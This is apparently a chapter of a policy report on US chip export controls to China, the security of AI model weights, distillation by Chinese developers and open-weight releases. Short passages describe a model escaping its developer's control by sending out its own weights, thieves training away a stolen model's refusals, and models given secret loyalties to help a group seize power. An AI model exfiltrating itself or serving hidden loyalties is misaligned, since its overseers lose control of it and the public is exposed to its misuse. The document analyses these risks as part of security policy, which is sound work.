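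Nvidia long played down the smuggling of its AI chips. In May 2025, CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting them. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, add that Huang maintained the company had complied with export controls. Both statements could be true, since Nvidia's customers could break the rules even if Nvidia followed them. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, notes that senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), House Democrats want the records of a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore, and lawmakers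 are examining whether American officials mishandled it.

Nvidia's accounts do not show how many chips are diverted. Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025 that revenue billed to Singapore had risen 80% in a year, to $10.1 billion. Nvidia said it almost always shipped these products elsewhere, and that American customers accounted for 99% of the revenue from controlled data-centre chips billed there. A billing address is weak evidence of where a chip ends up, so these figures neither prove nor rule out wrongdoing.

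Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. A developer in Shanghai can rent a data centre in Malaysia, send its training data there and download the finished weights. Until recently this was mostly legal, because the controls applied to shipping a chip rather than using it. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. It also reports that Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thinks this training may have happened in foreign data centres.

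BIS moved to restrict such renting in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other embargoed countries. It also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. These country-based licences revive part of the idea behind the Biden caps, but cover only suspected diversion routes.

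Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. If that estimate is roughly right, Nvidia had far more at stake in Southeast Asia than in its licensed sales to China. Kress, however, pointed to a backlog of orders for newer chips and said overall revenue would not suffer.

The rule also revealed a division within the government. When announcing it, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual remark for an agency about its own regulation. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reports that the Treasury and Commerce secretaries disagree over chip exports. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce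 Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### How a chip could prove where it is

Several proposals would have chips report their own location. One method relies on the speed of light:

1. A server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip whose owner claims to keep it nearby.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
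3. The server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 400 km away.

A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a signal from there. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and replies from another machine, and if a chip stops replying, that shows only that something is wrong. The method also doesn't show who is renting the chip.

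On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced measures that also address renting. It will require "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out computing power, to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of the people using its advanced chips, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, and that the software can track processors for government audits. Those audits matter because Nvidia would otherwise be checking its own customers with its own software.

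Congress may make some of this compulsory. Lawmakers want to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal sets out their terms:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
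- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. By the end of November, Nvidia was promising to support congressional limits on which chips, and how many, may go to countries of concern. Nvidia changed its position the day before Huang's first closed-door hearing, so it may have acted more from pressure than from conviction. On 3 December the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed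 the bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). An advocate for AI safety legislation put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at as much as 65% (Marketplace, *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026).

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that few Chinese AI developers will switch to another maker's chips as long as they can buy Nvidia's. AI developers write much of their code for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, and would have to rewrite and retest it to use other chips. If Nvidia's sales stop, it argues, Chinese developers will have to buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers, whose chips will improve with the extra money and experience and may then compete with American chips in other countries. Huang blamed the controls for the success of Chinese chip makers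 in an interview described in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*.

The Trump White House often made the same argument, which also suited its hopes for exports and a trade deal. But events in 2026 count against it. Washington allowed the sale of a good chip, Chinese companies wanted it, and Beijing still blocked most shipments. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Nvidia could fairly reply that three years of bans had taught Beijing not to trust an American supplier. China's choice in 2026 doesn't show what it would have done if the United States had never restricted sales.

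A ban on selling advanced AI chips to China helps Chinese chip makers if they lack customers. But if they lack machines and memory, they already sell whatever they can make, and extra demand can do little for them in the short run. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official who favours controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This suggests that Chinese chip makers are short of supply, and that controls on chip-making machines do more to slow the replacement of Nvidia chips with Chinese ones than selling Nvidia chips could. ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, would bear much of the cost of those controls.

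Supporters of restricting chip sales argue that the Chinese army could use advanced chips for weapons, surveillance and hacking, and that China's government could require private developers to share their models. Anthropic has backed chip controls since before the Trump administration's reversals, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors have fewer chips. But Amodei was criticising Nvidia, a supplier that had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible.

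### How many months do the controls buy?

For someone who wants to avoid catastrophe, a lead over China matters only if it makes catastrophe less likely. The usual safety argument for denying China advanced chips has three premises: chip controls slow frontier AI in China, a larger American lead gives American developers time to be cautious, and those developers use that time for safety.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how large the effect in the first premise could be. If the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of g each year for both the leader and its rival, and the leader has r times as much, the rival reaches the leader's present level after 12 × ln(r) / ln(g) months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, has estimated growth of four- to fivefold a year. With g at 4.5, halving a rival's compute sets it back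 by 12 × 0.69 / 1.50, or about five and a half months.

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. If the rival's methods improve just as quickly, its effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year, and every delay shrinks:

| Rival's share of the leader's compute | Delay from compute alone | Delay with efficiency gains |
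|---|---|---|
| One half | 5.5 months | 3.2 months |
| One quarter | 11.1 months | 6.4 months |
| One tenth | 18.4 months | 10.6 months |

The delays grow if export controls also slow the growth of the rival's compute. If the rival's compute triples each year while the leader's grows 4.5-fold, the rival falls another three months behind every year, before accounting for efficiency gains.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the chips in Hong Kong could help. Suppose Chinese developers already had the equivalent of one million H200s, a figure invented for illustration. Another 600,000 would multiply their compute by 1.6, which would advance them by just under four months, or about two months if efficiency gains are included. This is an upper limit for training, because it assumes that developers use all their chips for training and share them perfectly.

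The actual gap between American and Chinese models may be smaller than the difference in computing power implies. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China 15%. That fivefold difference would imply a lag of about seven months with efficiency gains and thirteen without, but one estimate that Reuters cited in December 2026 put Chinese models only about 90 days behind. Epoch's survey missed many clusters, and China's total would not include smuggled or rented chips. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, and chip controls do not prevent this.

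The short gap between American and Chinese models is weaker evidence against export controls than critics claim. If the leading Chinese models did train on Blackwell chips, they owe part of their success to leaks in the controls, and tighter controls might have widened the gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. Liang would benefit from an end to the controls, but other Chinese buyers take risks to obtain banned chips, which also suggests that the controls limit access.

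A country whose best models are only slightly behind may still be able to run far fewer copies of them. With a fifth of the compute, it can run roughly a fifth as many AI agents to look for software flaws or do AI research. Chip controls probably affect how much AI work China can do more than how good its best model is.

### Would American developers use the time for safety?

A three-month lead allows a three-month pause at most, and less if the leader wants to stay ahead afterwards. That would be enough for a round of testing and some repairs, but probably not for solving a basic problem in controlling AI. The lead also belongs to the country, not to any one company. If Anthropic waits three months, OpenAI or Google can overtake it long before a Chinese developer does. To use the whole lead for caution, American companies would have to slow down together, or the government would have to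 make them.

There are a few signs that the government might rein in AI development at home. The administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, as Jim VandeHei reported, and has persuaded companies to pause their work on breaking encryption. But in both cases officials were largely trying to control dangerous knowledge and keep it from foreign spies, and a government with those aims may let developers build more capable systems in secret. Most of the politicians who support chip controls want to win the AI race. Scott opened the December hearing by saying that "losing this race is not an option," according to Hendrix. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports the same controls and also wants to rein in AI development at home. She is one of the few politicians with both aims, and people who support chip controls for safety reasons need allies like her.

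The third premise is the weakest because American developers could use a longer lead to build faster just as easily as to do more testing, and nothing in the chip controls affects that choice.

Denying China advanced chips has another benefit that does not depend on American restraint. Suppose an American developer builds a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software and gives it first to the people who maintain that software. The longer it takes for a comparable model to appear elsewhere, the more time they have to fix the flaws. The delay is especially useful if the later model has open weights, as many of the leading Chinese ones do, because criminals can then download it. This benefit depends on chip controls delaying such models and on defenders using the time well. The second condition is easier to meet than general restraint, because companies have a strong interest in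 fixing their software.

### Does denial make a race more likely?

The main safety objection to denying China the chips is that it changes what China's leaders want. A government that sees its rival trying to hold back its whole AI industry has a reason to treat AI as a contest for survival, spend more on it and distrust proposals for restraint. In July 2026, Beijing condemned the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its refusal of H200s also suggests it now cares more about independence than quick access to compute.

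It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. China was spending heavily on domestic chips before 2022, and in 2017 its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Selling chips to China would not have ended that ambition, and it would have given Chinese developers more compute to pursue it.

Denying China advanced chips could also raise the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state may strike first if it expects a rival to gain a decisive lead, and denial is meant to lengthen the American lead. It also gives China less to lose from a war over Taiwan that destroys TSMC's factories, since China cannot buy their best chips anyway. But China still depends on Taiwan for many ordinary chips, and a war over the island would be ruinous for reasons unrelated to AI. The effect of denial on the chance of war is probably small, but even a small change matters a great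 deal between nuclear powers.

Denying China advanced AI chips on national-security grounds has probably reduced the risk of misuse more than the sales Nvidia wanted would have. If Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China since 2022, Chinese developers would almost certainly have far more compute today, and their strongest models would probably have appeared sooner. This advantage is only a matter of months, and it depends partly on enforcement that failed for years. It is much less clear whether denial has also reduced the risk of losing control of AI or the risk of war.

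Nvidia's supporters also argue that a country selling chips has leverage because it can threaten to stop, and that it loses this leverage once it cuts off sales. But a ban can give leverage too, because the government can offer to lift it, as the Trump administration did with the H20 in 2025. The administration asked for rare-earth magnets in return. It could also have asked for AI safety concessions, such as access for inspectors to large data centres or limits on the release of dangerous models, though China might not have agreed.

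If the AI OVERWATCH Act became law in December 2026, no president could offer China Blackwell-class chips before the middle of 2028 without going back to Congress, even in return for an agreement on AI safety.

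## Protecting model weights from theft and copying

Chip controls slow a rival that has to train its own models, but a rival that steals a finished model can skip the training. The weights of a frontier model fit on a few hard drives. Companies and security agencies both want to prevent theft, but they disagree about how much protection is enough and who should pay for it. They agree more readily about distillation, a way of copying a model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

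### Why theft is a safety problem

A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot cut off the thief's access. The thief can also train away the model's refusals, as users of open-weight models do. In 2023 researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Running a model is also cheap. The American research organisation RAND (2024) put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

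A secret theft can be worse than a public release in one respect, because defenders don't know what the attackers have. RAND warns that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. But a theft gives fewer people the model than a release does, at least until the thief loses it too. The NSA lost some of its own hacking tools this way. In April 2017 unknown hackers published tools they had taken from the agency, and a month later North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, a program that locked some 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

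Theft could also erase a country's lead overnight. If Chinese models trail American ones by about 90 days, one successful theft would close the gap until the next American model, or for longer if the thief steals that too or uses the first one to speed up its own research. A thief short of chips could run only a limited number of copies. But a government that suspects a theft no longer knows how strong its rival is, which makes a crisis more dangerous.

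Good security also protects against the model itself. A model trying to escape its developer's control would have to send its weights to outside computers, and limits on outgoing data would hinder it just as they would hinder a spy.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins, and sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

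| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
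| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

SL3 is the first security level at which employees count as a threat, and the threat is serious. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China. Ding had pasted material from Google's files into a notes program, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

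Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. If the hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes more than seven months, which gives the company that long to notice. But a public chatbot has to send out far more than this. Ten thousand people each receiving 400 bytes of text a second add up to 4 megabytes a second, enough to copy the whole model in six days. A company therefore also has to check that the outgoing data is really text for customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are worth having.

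### What the strongest protection costs

The most capable intelligence agencies collect software flaws that nobody else knows about, so they can probably get into any system they can reach. RAND judged that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from them. SL5 therefore keeps weights off outside networks except when the model is serving customers. Spies would then have to work through the company's staff, so the company must vet and supervise employees and stop them from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. It must also write most of its own software or get it from extremely reliable suppliers. Nobody may connect a laptop to a critical machine, even to diagnose a failure.

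These security measures slow research, because researchers normally want to copy a model, alter it and try things out quickly. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Vetting is a particular problem for AI companies. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

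Model weights are also easier to guard than research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable method can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. To protect its methods too, a company has to restrict what colleagues tell each other. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on one model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in the office.

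Suppose a developer that cares only about its lead is three months ahead of a foreign rival, and strict security would slow its research by 10%. It would lose 1.2 months of progress a year to strict security, and all three months of its lead to a theft. Strict security is then worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophe may see no loss in slower progress at the frontier, except where it delays safety research, and would consider a stolen model without safeguards worse than a lost lead.

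In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being. Engineers have since begun drafting detailed requirements for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, is meant to make the level compatible with productive research.

### Where the companies stand

*Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that no leading company announces which security level it has reached. Companies have good reason not to, since attackers would also like to know. The talk also says that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops.

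The companies' published frameworks indicate how much security they aim for. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target Anthropic in particular. This puts it near SL3. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment in giving SL5 as an example of something one company could not achieve alone. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels directly, recommending SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's framework requires strong security for dangerous models but does not use RAND's scale.

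Outside assessments are few and less reassuring. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, concluded that the leading American data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Gladstone has an interest in finding such dangers because it sells advice on them, but its conclusion is consistent with the companies' own commitments, which show that, at least on paper, they were preparing for criminals rather than a determined foreign state.

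The levels may also offer less protection over time. In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, researchers who worked on the levels call for a national sprint to SL5 and warn that AI models will increasingly help weaker attackers. A criminal gang with a good enough model might get past defences designed to stop gangs without one.

### Who should pay to keep spies out

A company has good commercial reasons to stop a competitor from stealing its model, but weaker ones to stop a spy agency. Spies who use a stolen model to hack power grids do not take the developer's customers, and the developer may never hear of the theft. The victims of the hacking bear most of the loss. This helps explain why the companies' commitments do not extend to defending against state spies.

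In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read staff discussions about its technology. According to *The New York Times*, OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but nobody with better access to intelligence had a chance to check.

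Competition makes the problem worse because the first company to tighten security bears the full expense and delay, while the public gains little unless other companies follow. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 34%. If one company spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 1%, the overall chance falls only to 28%. If all four do so, it falls to 4%. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that one developer's security achieves much less if others do not follow.

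Security agencies want stronger protection than companies would choose, and they know far more about the attackers. RAND expects that SL5 will need their help. But an agency that helps design the defences also learns how to get past them, and it may want the model for its own operations. The NSA's Clipper chip provided strong encryption but let the government keep a key to decrypt the messages, and companies have reason to fear a similar arrangement for model weights. The agencies' own security is also imperfect, as the theft of the NSA's hacking tools showed.

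Even so, the agencies' preference for strong security is the safer one. If companies had their way, each would protect its weights roughly as much as its own potential losses justified, and everyone's safety would depend on the company with the weakest security. The agencies could reduce the danger of their involvement by sharing intelligence and testing the defences without getting standing access to the weights.

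### The rule that briefly covered weights

In January 2025 the US government's diffusion rule, known mostly for its worldwide chip caps, put model weights under export control for the first time. It also made security a condition for storing advanced weights abroad. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the aim as keeping advanced closed weights from "non-trusted actors".

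The control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about two months' work for 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their top speed. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that it exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a rival could simply download something better. A developer needed a licence to send covered weights anywhere abroad. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could do without one, and could even store weights in most other countries, though not in China or other countries under arms embargoes. In return their data centres had to meet conditions that BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets out in detail:

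- Weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used.
- Operators had to limit outgoing data. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, that connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.
- An independent assessor had to certify the site each year against a strict federal security standard.
- The rooms with the servers could have no windows, and the site needed either constant patrols or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes.
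- Operators had to vet staff who could enter unescorted, and exclude anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.

These conditions combined parts of SL3 and SL4, so they required more than some companies were probably doing at home. But they applied only to weights sent abroad, so a developer that kept its weights on American servers did not have to meet them. Export licensing also does not stop spies from stealing weights. BIS claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere on chips made with American technology, but Gibson Dunn doubted it could enforce this.

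The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Judging by Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the objections to it had little to do with weights. The status of the weights control was unclear for the next year and a half. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not mentioned the control. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was not a final action, and the rule remained in the regulations.

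In November 2026, BIS removed the old rule, including its export category for model weights and the security conditions attached to that category. Those conditions were the most detailed standard for securing weights that the government had written, and it dropped them as part of a dispute about selling chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that nobody had ever enforced the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, its exemption for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its chip controls survive. The new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies start at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s.

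### How distillation works

A competitor can also learn a good deal from a model by asking it questions. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Using it on someone else's model works like this:

1. The copier collects a large number of questions, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, through ordinary accounts and saves the answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful.
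3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict each answer one token at a time. If the student gave a probability q to the token that the teacher actually wrote, its error is −ln q. That is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.01 when q is 0.99. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the total error smaller.

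A student model trained on a teacher model's answers never receives the teacher's weights, and it usually remains weaker. But the answers cost far less than the research behind them. At $15 per million tokens, the 2025 list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output, ten billion tokens cost $150,000.

The copier still needs a capable model to start with. DeepSeek trained the base of its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens is less than a tenth of one percent of that. Distillation mostly helps in the later stages of training, when a model already trained on much of the internet learns to reason, write code and use tools.

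### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories by October, and noted that the published figures do not show how much Chinese AI overall depends on distillation.

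The US government went further in September. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these firms' development strategy. They also described resellers called "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations, and programs that switch routes when a company blocks one.

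The broad accusation is plausible, since the companies and the agencies both describe it in detail, but some of the details are wrong or weak. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but their dates still don't fit. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download for free. A few billion tokens also seem too few to be the core of anything, unless they are exceptionally well chosen.

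China dismissed the claims shortly before planned talks with the United States (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). It also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to restrict Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1. The company denied deliberately training on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many of them. That explanation is quite possible, but it does not address Anthropic's later claims about fraudulent accounts.

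### Does stopping distillation make anyone safer?

American developers argue that a model copied by training on another model's outputs has the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is partly right, because the copier can leave the original's refusals out of the training data. But if the original refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the copy doesn't learn that explanation from it. The copy mainly learns general skills, and how dangerous it is depends on which ones.

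Developers have an obvious commercial interest in preventing copying. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on their answers, and this applies to a careful European start-up as much as to a Chinese laboratory. A rule meant purely for safety would distinguish between the two. But Anthropic also gave up revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they were based. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision also served Anthropic's market position, since those companies might have been training their own models on the answers they paid for.

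The best safety case for preventing copying concerns models that can find flaws in software. The agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. K3 has open weights, and its release in the summer of 2026 set off an argument in Washington. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) described that argument as a year's unresolved debate squeezed into one news cycle. If distillation brought such a model forward by a month, people who repair software had a month less to fix flaws before criminals could download it. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much time distillation saved.

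Blocking distillation usually seems to protect a company's market position, but it seems to protect safety when the copied skill is dangerous and the copier intends to publish the weights. It is also hard. Martindale reports that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that copiers can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. A company mainly worried about safety would put its strictest identity checks on access to its model's most dangerous abilities, even if it lost honest customers, and worry less about people copying the model's writing style.

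### Who can inspect a locked-down company?

Tight security can itself be dangerous. If only a few dozen people are allowed to access the most capable model, those people and the officials who vet them largely decide what it does, and outsiders cannot easily find out. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research group Forethought warned in 2025 that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to seize power. An employee who discovered such a plan might have to break secrecy rules to prove it.

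Poor security would not solve this problem, because a stolen model goes to a spy agency or a criminal gang, which answers to the public even less than a company does. Intruders who can copy weights may also be able to tamper with them, and Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend strong security, partly to stop anyone from giving a model secret loyalties. An auditor can inspect a model without being able to copy it, by questioning it, running tests and reading the logs through a restricted interface. Chemical inspectors work under similar limits when they check a plant while the owner covers unrelated equipment.

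That answer is sound in principle, but it depends on companies and governments letting auditors in. RAND's SL5 calls for protecting weights as strongly as top-secret intelligence, so auditors would probably need security clearances, which a government can refuse to give its critics.

Defences against distillation already make independent testing harder. Since 2024 OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models from users, citing competitive advantage as one motive. The NSA, CISA and FBI now advise companies to look out for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. A safety researcher who opens an account and sends thousands of test questions looks much like a copier, so the company might alter the answers and the researcher could unknowingly publish false results. Companies could exempt testers who register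 in advance, but they would then be choosing who tests them.

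## Releasing model weights to everyone

Some developers publish their model weights, which others spend heavily to guard. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, only eleven days after it announced the model. A developer that misjudges the dangers of such a release cannot recall the weights.

### Why some firms give weights away

A company that gives away an expensive model usually expects to earn the money back elsewhere. Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol. If one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Chips are a complement of AI models, so Nvidia gains when models are free, and it publishes its own Nemotron models. Cloud companies gain in the same way. A free model can still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each,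 they take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model.

Meta earns its money from advertising, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to AI models was not its business. He added that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. If outside programmers build tools for Meta's Llama models, Meta can use those tools, and the programmers are less likely to switch to other models. Free models also take customers from rivals. Meta claimed that developers could run its largest Llama 3.1 model for about half of what OpenAI's GPT-4o cost. A year later, when Meta was spending heavily on hiring for its own attempt at superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote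 that it would have to be careful about what it published. His caution may have been sincere, but by then Meta also had more to lose from giving away its best work.

Chinese developers have a further reason to release their weights. Many foreign companies do not want to send customer data to China, and open weights let them use Chinese models without doing so. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent, and told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). In October 2026, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

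### Why closed developers call openness dangerous

OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that the most capable models should need a licence or registration, and Anthropic argues for safety requirements that grow stricter as models grow more capable. A company that publishes its weights would find such rules harder to meet because it cannot monitor its users or withdraw the model, so the rules would help the companies that proposed them. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue, customer data and customers' dependence on the developer, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A closed developer may therefore want more restriction than is good for society, while an open developer may want too little because misuse mostly harms people outside the company.

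OpenAI's practice has changed with the market. In 2019 it took almost nine months to publish the largest version of GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, because it worried about misuse. It then kept its main language models closed for years. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August OpenAI published two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers took the useful precaution of training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

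### American agencies do not agree either

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, completed the review of open weights ordered by President Biden. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and prepare to act if they appeared. That was reasonable advice for the models of 2024, but it only works if somebody keeps watching for those signs and has the power to intervene.

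The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them, partly because the administration hoped that American ones would become the world's standard, but left developers to choose between open and closed release. Commercial policy and national strategy coincided here, since wider use of American models abroad means less use of Chinese ones.

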